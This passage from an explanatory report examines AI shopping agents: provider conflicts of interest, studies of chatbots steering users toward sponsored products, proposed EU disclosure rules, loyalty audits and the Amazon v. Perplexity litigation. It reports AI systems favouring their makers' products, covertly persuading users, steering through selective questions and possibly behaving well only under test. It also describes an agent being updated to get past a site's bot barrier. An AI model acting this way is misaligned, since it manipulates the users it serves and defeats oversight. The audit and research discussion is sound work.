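| Marketplace | Seller fees and advertising | More sales for sellers that pay higher fees, or for its own brands |
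| AI company | Subscriptions, advertising, commissions | Payments from merchants |
| Operating-system maker | Devices, app-store fees, payments for default positions | More use of its own apps and its partners' services |
| Non-profit | Donations, memberships, grants, sometimes affiliate fees | Affiliate fees from particular shops |

Agents supplied by retailers are already a large business. According to Amazon figures cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, more than 300 million customers have used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which contributed to nearly $12 billion in annualised sales. Its users at least know that it belongs to a retailer.

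The conflict of interest is harder to see in a phone's built-in agent. Evidence in a US antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. A florist could likewise pay to be the agent's default. Even a non-profit may have a financial interest in what people buy. Consumer Reports, for example, earns affiliate fees when readers buy through some of the links on its site.

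### How the provider earns its money

Suppose two florists sell equally good bouquets. Rosehill charges $24 and pays no commission, while Fernley charges $28 and pays 10% to any agent that brings it a customer. A provider that depends on commissions earns $2.80 if its agent picks Fernley and nothing if it picks Rosehill. If the agent picks Fernley, the user pays $4 more, probably without knowing that Rosehill exists.

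With advertising, the florist Fernley pays the agent's provider for a prominent position or a favorable description, whether or not the user buys. A provider that sells data has less reason to care which florist gets the order, but it gains when the agent learns more about the user than the order requires, such as who the flowers are for.

A subscription removes these incentives but adds others. The provider pays for the computation each time the agent reads a page, so if it charges a flat fee, it saves money when the agent stops searching early. In the CAVEAT tests, stopping after the first of 88 pages of results meant missing the best product every time. The provider also has little reason to tell users when they hardly need the agent any more. A company can also charge $20 a month and still take commissions.

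### What the assistant companies have promised

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort. In January 2026, the company announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Its more expensive plans would have no adverts.

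OpenAI had introduced purchases inside ChatGPT a few months earlier, with merchants paying a fee on each completed sale. It said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled in-chat checkout. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, which is plausible because buying in the chat is quicker. But OpenAI also earns a fee when users buy this way, and an outsider can't tell which reason matters more.

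Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant Claude free of adverts, sponsored links and answers influenced by advertisers, though it could still change the policy if it explained why. In January 2026, Google began a pilot that let advertisers show discounts to people shopping in AI Mode, its conversational search. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising in most countries. Meta, which earns almost all its revenue from advertising, also makes the personal agent Muse.

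These are policy promises, which companies can revise. They also mainly describe what a company does in its own app. Another business can build a shopping agent on the same model and give it different instructions.

### Evidence that assistants steer users

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots use manipulative tactics without being told to. The researchers sent 660 prompts to 14 models and used other language models to check the replies for six kinds of behaviour. These included favouring the developer's own products (for example, when a user asked which chatbot was best), encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend, and changing the meaning of a text while rewording it.

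One study found dark patterns in 48% of chatbot replies on average, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. The prompts were written to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The study does show that a chatbot can favour its maker without anyone asking it to.

The best evidence on sponsored products comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

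| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

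Placement alone barely affected these readers, although it worked best on GPT-5.6 Sol when that model did the shopping itself. Conversation did persuade them. When the chatbot had to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but it still sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search page, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

All five models in the experiment, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, promoted the sponsored books when told to, with no significant differences between them. An agent's loyalty therefore depends more on the company that writes its instructions than on the model it uses.

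It is less clear how much the steering harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups exposed to persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Sponsorship was random and the books were free, so the sponsored ones were no worse or more expensive on average. A real sponsor has to recover the commission it pays, so a real agent's users may lose more.

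Users can't rely on a drop in the quality of replies to reveal the advertising either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing a model to work adverts into its replies lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

Users can easily defeat some of this steering if they read the agent's answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. When the user added a sentence or two (about 30 tokens) asking for a table, the effect disappeared on every model. Presumably this works because the model has to put Rosehill's $24 next to Fernley's $28, when it could otherwise leave out the cheaper florist. The study treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that user education won't solve. The table also helps only if someone looks at it, and people who have delegated the purchase may not.

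An agent can also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility with simulated shoppers. Suppose Fernley delivers the same day, while Rosehill takes two days but guarantees that its flowers last a week. An agent that asks "Would you like them today?" but never asks how long the flowers should last will recommend Fernley. The recommendation fits everything the user said, and everything the agent wrote is true.

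Sponsorship can also reach the agent through its tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures advertising served by MCP servers, which are outside services that an agent connects to through the Model Context Protocol for data or functions. A florist could pay the operator of such a service to promote its bouquets, and the agent's provider might not be paid or even know about it.

### Regulators' warnings and a more hopeful view

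The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, warned businesses in March 2026 that they remain responsible for what their AI agents do. According to the law firm Cripps, the CMA expects businesses to design agents to comply with consumer law, monitor and test their output, intervene when they behave unlawfully, and fix problems quickly. The CMA won't accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as an excuse, and has made agentic AI an enforcement priority.

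The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is, and since 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking that law. Obeying consumer law is a lower standard than loyalty. An agent that describes Fernley's bouquet truthfully and discloses the commission may well be acting lawfully while costing its user $4.

Consumer Reports is more optimistic. It runs a project called Loyal Agents with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, which treats loyalty as something developers can define, build in and test. The project bases its idea of loyalty on the duty of a lawyer or trustee to put a client's interests ahead of their own. Loyalty is easier to test in software than in a human adviser, because a tester can give the software the same request a thousand times, with and without a payment, and see whether the answer changes.

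Legislators are beginning to consider such duties. In the United States, Senate bill S. 5051 would create a registration framework in which agent providers certify that they meet certain duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The European Commission's proposal is more specific about money.

### What Articles 26 and 27 would require

Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act cover shopping agents. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment draws on, considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch says they should keep agents from becoming "double agents". In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he adds that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's AI Act regulates AI agents that buy things.

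The rules apply to an "automated system", meaning software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into contracts, without human intervention. Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows, which reads this definition as including simple tools that follow fixed rules. A program that reorders coffee when it runs low could therefore count, even if it uses no AI.

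Article 26 binds any trader that offers such a system to consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy:

- confirm every contract that the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
- confirm nothing, so that the agent buys alone.

The provider would have to send the consumer a lasting record of this choice, and the consumer could change it at any time. Each time before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the consumer key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Consumers who let the agent buy without asking would keep their usual rights, according to the proposal's recitals.

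According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26(4)(b) requires an agent to disclose when its provider is paid to suggest a purchase or has another conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must also obtain the consumer's confirmation in these cases, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example.

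Article 27 covers purchases where the seller also uses an automated system, and relaxes some of the seller's duties to provide information. This makes sense where no person would read the information. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, although commissions on loans and insurance can be far larger than those on flowers.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that a breach of any article in the chapter, including these two, would count as an unfair commercial practice in itself. An authority would have to show that the agent didn't disclose a commission, but wouldn't have to show that the commission changed what anyone bought.

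### The rule applied to two agents

Suppose two users each ask an agent for a bouquet under $30 and give it full autonomy. One pays $5 a month for an agent whose provider takes no money from merchants. The other uses a free agent whose provider earns commissions. Both agents find a $24 bouquet from Rosehill and a $28 one from Fernley.

The subscription agent can buy from Rosehill at once. The free agent may do so too, because Rosehill doesn't pay the agent's provider, but then the provider earns nothing. If the free agent proposes Fernley, it has to stop and tell the user something like "We receive $2.80 from this florist. Buy the bouquet for $28?"

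Legal 500 concludes that the rule makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". This puts providers with conflicts of interest at a commercial disadvantage, since people use agents to avoid interruptions. A provider funded by commissions can offer uninterrupted shopping only if it recommends merchants that don't pay it or stops taking commissions.

However, the free agent may still be cheaper for a user who approves every request. A bouquet from Fernley costs $4 more than one from Rosehill, so ordering one a month adds $48 a year, which is less than the $60 subscription. The subscription saves money only from the 16th such order, although the price difference on a single holiday or laptop could exceed $60.

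The rule is stricter than necessary in some cases. If every florist paid the agent the same $2, the provider would have no reason to prefer one over another, but the agent would still have to ask each time. The rule could also miss some conflicts. A provider that sells its users' purchase histories gets paid whichever florist they use, so no payment relates to a particular contract. It's also unclear whether the rule would find a conflict in a florist's own agent, since the provider is the seller and gains from every order. If so, a florist could never offer fully automatic weekly flowers through its own agent.

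### Objections to disclosure and confirmation

Users may approve these requests without thinking, as many people do with cookie banners. If nine in ten users accept Fernley's bouquet, the provider earns an average of $2.52 per request and has little reason to change. In discussing the off switch for addictive features, Domínguez de Olazábal describes how companies turned cookie consent into an obstacle course and how the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law. The criticism applies equally to this confirmation.

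The e-book experiment also suggests that disclosure alone does little, since the warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to people's choices. Article 26 goes further by pausing the purchase until the user answers a question, and interruptions just before a choice did help in the *AI Watchdog* experiment. But an independent monitor wrote those warnings, whereas Article 26 leaves the question to the provider, which wants the commission and could put a bright "Get my flowers" button beside a pale "Keep looking". The proposal's general ban on manipulative design would also cover that screen, but someone would have to check that the provider complied.

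Disclosure can even make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they gave higher figures than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised did worse. The managers who decide how hard an agent should sell might also feel that disclosure releases them from a duty, even though the software itself doesn't.

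More seriously, the confirmation covers only the contract the agent proposes. The user learns that Fernley pays the provider $2.80, but not that Rosehill sells an equally good bouquet for $24. A better version would require the agent to also show the best offer it found from a merchant that doesn't pay the provider. "This florist pays us $2.80. A similar bouquet costs $24 elsewhere" gives the user a reason to pause and an alternative. The provider could still narrow the search so that the agent never finds Rosehill, and no confirmation screen can reveal that.

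The strictest alternative is to ban commissions. The UK did this for retail investment advice at the end of 2012, which removed advisers' incentive to recommend the products that paid them most. Advisers then had to charge their clients directly, and many people with small savings stopped getting advice. A similar ban on agents' commissions would probably leave some people with a weaker free agent or none at all. A ban might still be justified for mortgages, but it doesn't seem justified for purchases like a $28 bouquet.

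A provider could also reduce the conflict itself by hiding commissions from the agent that chooses the bouquet and having a separate program collect them afterwards. If the provider also passed the commission on to the user, Fernley's bouquet would cost $25.20 after the refund, and the agent could compare that price fairly with Rosehill's $24. The user would still have to trust the provider's description of its own system.

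### How an outsider could audit loyalty

An audit would test that description by comparing what the agent buys when a commission is available with what it buys when there is none. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. But an auditor who can switch the commission on and off can measure its effect without that access, whether the bias comes from the model, its instructions or a ranking program that runs before the model does.

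The auditor would write several hundred realistic requests, each with stated requirements and a price limit. For each request, it would run the agent from fresh accounts and randomly assign the commission to some of the runs. Everything else, including the florists' prices and pages, would stay the same. The auditor would record which product the agent chose, the total price, how many requirements the product met and whether the agent disclosed the commission and asked for approval.

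With 300 runs of each kind, the results for the two florists might look like this:

| Result (invented figures) | No commission | 10% commission from Fernley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent chose Fernley | 20% | 35% |
| Average price | $24.80 | $25.40 |
| Bouquet met every requirement | 96% | 96% |

The commission raises Fernley's share by 15 percentage points and costs users an average of 60 cents per order, with no loss in fit. No user would notice, but over a million orders users would pay $600,000 more and the provider would collect $980,000. Measuring price and fit separately matters because an agent can be biased without doing its users much harm. If both bouquets cost $24, for example, the bias would mainly hurt Rosehill.

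Detecting a small effect takes a much larger test. About 300 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise in Fernley's share from 20% to 30%, but detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 of each. If a run costs about $0.52, which is what Sun and colleagues spent per data broker, the smaller test would cost around $310 and the larger one nearly $6,800. A regulator or a consumer organisation could afford either.

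An auditor has to compare the same product with and without the commission. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) examines language models' bias towards particular brands in recommendations. If Fernley were a famous chain that paid commission, an auditor who compared it only with unknown florists could mistake the model's bias towards a familiar name for the effect of the commission.

Identical requests could also miss an agent that steers users through the questions it asks, because an agent told every preference at the start has nothing to ask. Some test shoppers should therefore begin with "I need flowers" and reveal that the bouquet must last a week only if the agent asks. The auditor can then check whether the agent asks about same-day delivery more often when Fernley pays. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people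 in general, and that language models used as judges have biases, including a preference for longer answers. Scoring fit against a written list of requirements avoids most of the judges' bias.

The hardest part for the auditor is controlling the commission. A provider could cooperate voluntarily, or a law could require it to. Without its help, the auditor would need merchants willing to join and leave the commission scheme in randomly chosen weeks. Comparing merchants that pay commission with those that don't would prove little, because the ones that pay may also have better prices or faster delivery.

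A provider might also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to cut emissions during tests. The auditor can make the test harder to recognise by using new accounts, ordinary-looking orders and volunteers' real purchases. The auditor would have to repeat the test after every major update, since a provider can change an agent's instructions overnight.

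## Getting access to services that would rather exclude the agent

An agent protects its user only on services where it can operate, even if it has passed a loyalty audit. Companies can keep agents off their sites in several ways.

| Means of exclusion | How it works | Effect on the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | Customers agree not to use automated tools | The pages still load, but the company can close the user's account |
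| Bot detection | Software checks the browser's identifier, the rhythm of clicks and the number of requests | The agent gets an error message or a CAPTCHA |
| Login checks | The site asks for a texted code or a fingerprint | The agent has to wait for the user |
| App-only features | A discount or a cancel button exists only in the phone app | An agent in a browser never sees it |
| Lawsuits | The company sues the agent's provider | Every user of the agent may lose access at once |

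Some of these barriers stop agents that nobody meant to single out, as CAPTCHAs did in the data-broker audit by Sun and colleagues.

### Security and advertising

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a lawyer's letter to the AI company Perplexity, Kaba (2025) explained why Amazon wanted the shopping agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, out of its store. One reason was security, because researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet and use it to steal data. Kaba also argued that Comet gave customers a worse experience because it might not choose the best price or delivery method and didn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer already had coming.

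These concerns are plausible, given how often agents have failed in tests. But the letter describes Amazon's store as helping customers find suitable products, without mentioning that sellers pay for prominent positions. Amazon sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *The Amazon-Perplexity Legal Fight Heralds the Start of the Shop Bot Wars*. Advertisers don't want to pay for adverts shown only to software, and EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon complains of having to filter out such views before charging advertisers. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

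In the CAVEAT tests, sponsored placement misled GPT-5.6 Sol more than any other method. This suggests that The Daily Upside is wrong to assume that paid placement does not influence agents. Amazon might therefore lose less advertising value to agents than it fears, if advertisers accepted agents as an audience.

Amazon would still lose some control over the customer. An outside agent can compare Amazon's prices with other shops' before the user sees an Amazon page, and it competes with Amazon's own assistant, Rufus.

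### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute began in 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop when Amazon objected. With Comet, the browser it released in July 2025, users sign in to their own Amazon accounts, and an optional Assistant clicks for them.

In August 2025, Amazon told Perplexity that agents in its store must identify themselves. Perplexity refused, and Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

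Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She had said at the hearing that people ought to be allowed to use such shopping assistants, but that she felt "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). About a week after the ruling, an appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

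On 4 August 2026, three judges of that court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the injunction. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers without permission. The judges therefore examined what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find a product:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
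3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The Assistant clicks the link, and the user's browser contacts Amazon again.

On this evidence, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and they read "whoever" as meaning a person, however advanced the software is.

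They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that this mattered because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for civil claims. Amazon's interpretation could therefore have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

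Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon claimed that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product, but the judges found this claim weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

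### How far the ruling protects agents

The ruling depends heavily on where the agent runs. In an earlier case, the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had acted on Facebook without going through a user's computer.

An agent whose browser runs on its provider's servers is in a weaker legal position than Comet, because its provider can't rely on the argument that won Perplexity's appeal. Running the browser there, as OpenAI's Operator did, does let an agent keep shopping after the user closes the laptop, though.

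The ruling also covers only the two anti-hacking laws. Several other claims remain possible:

- **Breach of contract.** A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. According to Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that these terms bind its users and not Perplexity.
- **Interference with a contract.** Amazon could argue that Perplexity leads customers to break the terms they agreed to.
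- **Trespass to chattels.** This covers interference with someone's property, including servers. In California, the owner generally has to show actual harm to the computer system, which is difficult if an agent loads about as many pages as a person would.
- **Circumvention.** American copyright law restricts ways around technical protections for copyrighted works. Perplexity's update of August 2025 might be relevant, though Amazon would have to show that its barrier protected such works.

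An earlier case shows how much these claims can matter. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

The contract claims could also affect users. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers, since the court found that they are the ones accessing its site. That would be terrible publicity, so Amazon would be more likely to suspend their accounts. The threat of suspension may be enough to make someone with years of orders and a library of e-books stop using an agent.

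In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful AI agents. The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's servers directly, it might be able to revive the hacking claims.

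Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that it keeps such details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both claims could be true, because Meta may store a password that its language model never reads. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) also reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

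The court's ruling doesn't prevent any of this. Amazon can't use the hacking laws against Comet on the facts the court considered, but the ruling doesn't require Amazon to let an agent in.

### Whether an agent should identify itself

Browsers identify themselves to websites by sending a short line of text called a user-agent string. Comet sends nearly the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon can't use it to tell the Assistant from a person. Perplexity points out in its brief that other browsers built on Chrome's open-source code do the same, and argues that no law requires a particular string.

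There are good reasons for agents to identify themselves. If attackers hijack an agent, a shop that can recognise it can pause its orders without locking out human customers. The shop can also work out whether a strange purchase was the customer's mistake or the software's. If every agent imitates a person, shops will probably respond with more CAPTCHAs and verification codes for everyone.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app runs its own marketplace, while a personal agent is more like an assistant the customer sends to the shop. Amazon also doesn't seem to follow Hendrickson's principle consistently. According to Perplexity's brief, Amazon's "Buy for Me" tool lists and buys products from other retailers' websites, often without the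 retailers' knowledge.

Perplexity argues that Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can block them and make customers look at adverts. Amazon's terms partly support this argument. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), they require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site. An agent that identified itself still couldn't sign in and buy anything without Amazon's separate permission.

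The dispute would be easier to settle if agents that identified themselves had a right of access. A shop could then require an agent to prove who runs it and that the customer authorised it, but could refuse it only for a specific reason, such as evidence of fraud. Without such a right, an agent that identifies itself is easy for the shop to block.

### What happened to ad blockers

Ad blockers have been changing web pages against website owners' wishes for more than 20 years. The German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, but in 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that offering the blocker was not unfair competition. The judges noted that publishers could defend themselves, for example by shutting out readers who refused to turn it off. As in the Amazon case, the court allowed the tool but did not require websites to admit its users.

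Axel Springer also argued that ad blockers infringe copyright by altering how a page's code runs in the browser. Lower courts disagreed, but in July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice sent that case back to be reconsidered. If the argument succeeds, agents that rewrite a page's buttons or remove its countdowns could also be found to infringe copyright.

Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, changed what ad blockers can do in its Chrome browser. Under the old rules, an extension could inspect each request a page made and use its own code to decide whether to stop it. Under the new rules, called Manifest V3, the extension generally has to give Chrome a list of filters in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google said the change would improve privacy, security and speed. By mid-2025, Chrome had disabled the full version of uBlock Origin, a blocker with tens of millions of users.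 Its developer offers a simpler replacement.

The immediate damage seems to have been smaller than critics feared. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos (2025) compared blockers built for the old and new rules and found no significant loss of effectiveness. Extensions can still edit pages, but they can no longer download new code after installation. Some responses to a site's changes may therefore have to wait for a new version to pass Google's review. A protective agent that runs as a Chrome extension faces the same constraint.

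In 2023, YouTube, which Google also owns, began refusing to play videos for people with ad blockers unless they turned the blockers off or paid for a subscription without adverts. Blocker developers responded with new filters, sometimes several times a day. YouTube has since experimented with inserting adverts into the video stream, which makes them harder to separate from the video.

Ad blockers have survived websites' attempts to exclude them, partly because they run on the user's device and partly because a failure does little harm. If a blocker stops working for a day, the user sees some adverts. Exclusion is a bigger problem for a shopping agent, because it can't complete an order on a site that refuses to serve it.

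### Unfollow Everything

Facebook lets users unfollow friends, groups and pages one by one without ending the friendships, and someone who unfollows them all has an almost empty news feed. Louis Barclay, a British developer, released a browser extension called Unfollow Everything that did the unfollowing automatically. It had much the same effect as the feed-removing extension that Lyngs and colleagues tested.

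In 2021, Facebook's lawyers demanded that Barclay withdraw the tool, and the company permanently disabled Barclay's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Barclay complied, partly because losing a case in Britain could have meant paying Facebook's legal costs. No court decided whether the tool was lawful.

In May 2024, Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sued Meta in California to get an answer before building a new version. Represented by lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute, he mainly argued that a US law protecting companies that host other people's posts also protects tools that let users filter out material they don't want. In November 2024, the judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman hadn't yet built the tool, but allowed him to sue again.

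The Amazon ruling would help defend such a tool against a hacking claim in California, since the tool would run in the user's own browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported Perplexity in that case, called the decision a win for user control. But the ruling wouldn't restore Barclay's accounts, and a developer who risks losing contact with friends has a strong reason to give up before any judge hears the case.

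### Approved access and its price

An agent can avoid most of these conflicts by using an interface the company provides for agents, often through one of the commerce protocols described earlier. Zach Shefska, head of the car-buying service CarEdge, gives two examples in an interview for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026). Walmart is building a way for approved agents to search its stock and help customers buy, and Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a Personal Agent Protocol that lets businesses recognise authorised agents.

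Approved access is more reliable because the agent doesn't have to navigate a page or get past bot detection. But the company decides what the agent can see and do. The table compares the two approaches at an imaginary florist.

| Task | On the florist's website | Through the florist's interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the cheapest bouquet | The agent can read every page | The agent gets the bouquets the florist chooses to return |
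| Compare prices with a competitor | The agent can open both sites | The interface's terms may forbid it |
| Buy the bouquet | Bot detection may stop the agent | The purchase is quick and reliable |
| Cancel a weekly subscription | The agent has to get through nine screens | The agent can do it only if the florist offers that function |

The florist has a strong reason to make buying easy for agents, but little reason to add a cancellation function. An agent with only approved access could therefore make spending easier without making it easier to cancel. The Daily Upside also raises the possibility that platforms will ban outside agents and require customers to use their own, which would give the agent a direct conflict of interest.

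A company can also raise the price of access once other businesses depend on it. In 2023, Reddit began charging $0.24 for every 1,000 requests that outside apps made to its interface. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, was making about seven billion requests a month, which would have cost about $20 million a year. Its developer, Christian Selig, shut the app down rather than pay.

An agent should therefore use an approved interface where it works well, such as for buying, but keep the ability to open the ordinary website in the user's browser. It can then check whether the website offers a cheaper bouquet, or cancel a subscription that the interface doesn't let it manage. This fallback works only if the company tolerates agents using its website this way.

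### Whether users have a right to send an agent

No law in force in the United States or the European Union gives people a general right to send an AI agent to an online shop or social network. People can usually authorise someone else to buy things for them, but a shop can usually refuse to deal with that person. The agent rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act mainly put duties on the agent's provider.

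Some narrower rights exist. California lets residents appoint an agent to make privacy requests, which is how Permission Slip works. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon and Meta, to give users free, continuous access to their own data, and users can authorise someone else to receive it. An agent could use this right to check what its user bought on Amazon last year, but the right covers only data, so the agent couldn't use it to place an order or cancel Prime.

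Since 2018, EU payments law has given people the right to let another company read their online payment accounts or start payments from them. That company needs a licence or registration and has to identify itself to the bank. The bank can't insist on a contract first, and it can refuse access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use. These rules pair required identification with a right of access, a combination missing from the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

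Extending this model to shops would be controversial. Even Shefska, whose company sells agents that negotiate with car dealers, doesn't think every business should have to negotiate with every agent, and he accepts that businesses need to check who authorised an agent. Registration would also cost money, which could favour large providers such as Meta over a small non-profit. But a small florist could comply without building a special interface, by letting registered agents use its existing website and setting its bot detection to recognise them.

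## How sellers and platforms adapt

The tests described so far put agents on websites designed for people. If half of a florist's customers started using agents that remove the unrequested vase, the florist would lose some income and probably respond. It can change its prices within minutes and redesign its pages within days. The effect of agents on a market therefore depends on how sellers respond and who pays for that response.

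### How protecting some buyers can raise the bill for others

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson set out a standard economic model of hidden charges in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). They wanted to explain why competition doesn't eliminate charges such as hotel fees and expensive printer ink, even though an honest competitor could apparently win customers by exposing them.

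Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. The hotel also charges $50 for parking, which costs it nothing to provide, and leaves this out of its advertisements. Some guests don't think about parking when they book and end up paying the $50. Others expect the charge and park elsewhere. If *a* is the share of guests who get caught, the average guest brings in 50*a* dollars on top of the room price. Competition that removes all profit pushes the room price down until total income equals cost:

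room price = 100 − 50*a*

| Guests caught | Room price | Caught guests pay | Guests who avoid the charge pay the hotel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $60 | $110 | $60 |
| 30% | $85 | $135 | $85 |
| 5% | $97.50 | $147.50 | $97.50 |

Guests caught by the parking charge subsidise those who avoid it. If agents reduce the share of caught guests from 80% to 30%, someone who has just acquired an agent pays $85 instead of $110. That saves $25, only half of the parking charge, because the room has become more expensive. Guests who were already careful and guests who still get caught each pay $25 more. The average bill stays at $100, so in this market agents shift costs between guests without lowering them overall.

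### Why easy avoidance doesn't end hidden charges

An honest hotel could charge $100 with free parking and warn everyone about its competitor's fee. But the warning also teaches guests how to use the competitor cheaply. Let *e* be the cost of avoiding the charge, including the time it takes to find other parking and the walk from there. An informed guest pays $100 at the honest hotel and 100 − 50*a* + *e* in total at the other one. The second amount is smaller whenever

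50*a* > *e*

As long as this holds, a hotel that exposes the charge attracts no guests by doing so. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". If avoiding the charge costs a guest $10, hiding it can remain profitable while more than 20% of guests pay it. An agent that finds other parking for the equivalent of $1 lowers that threshold to 2%.

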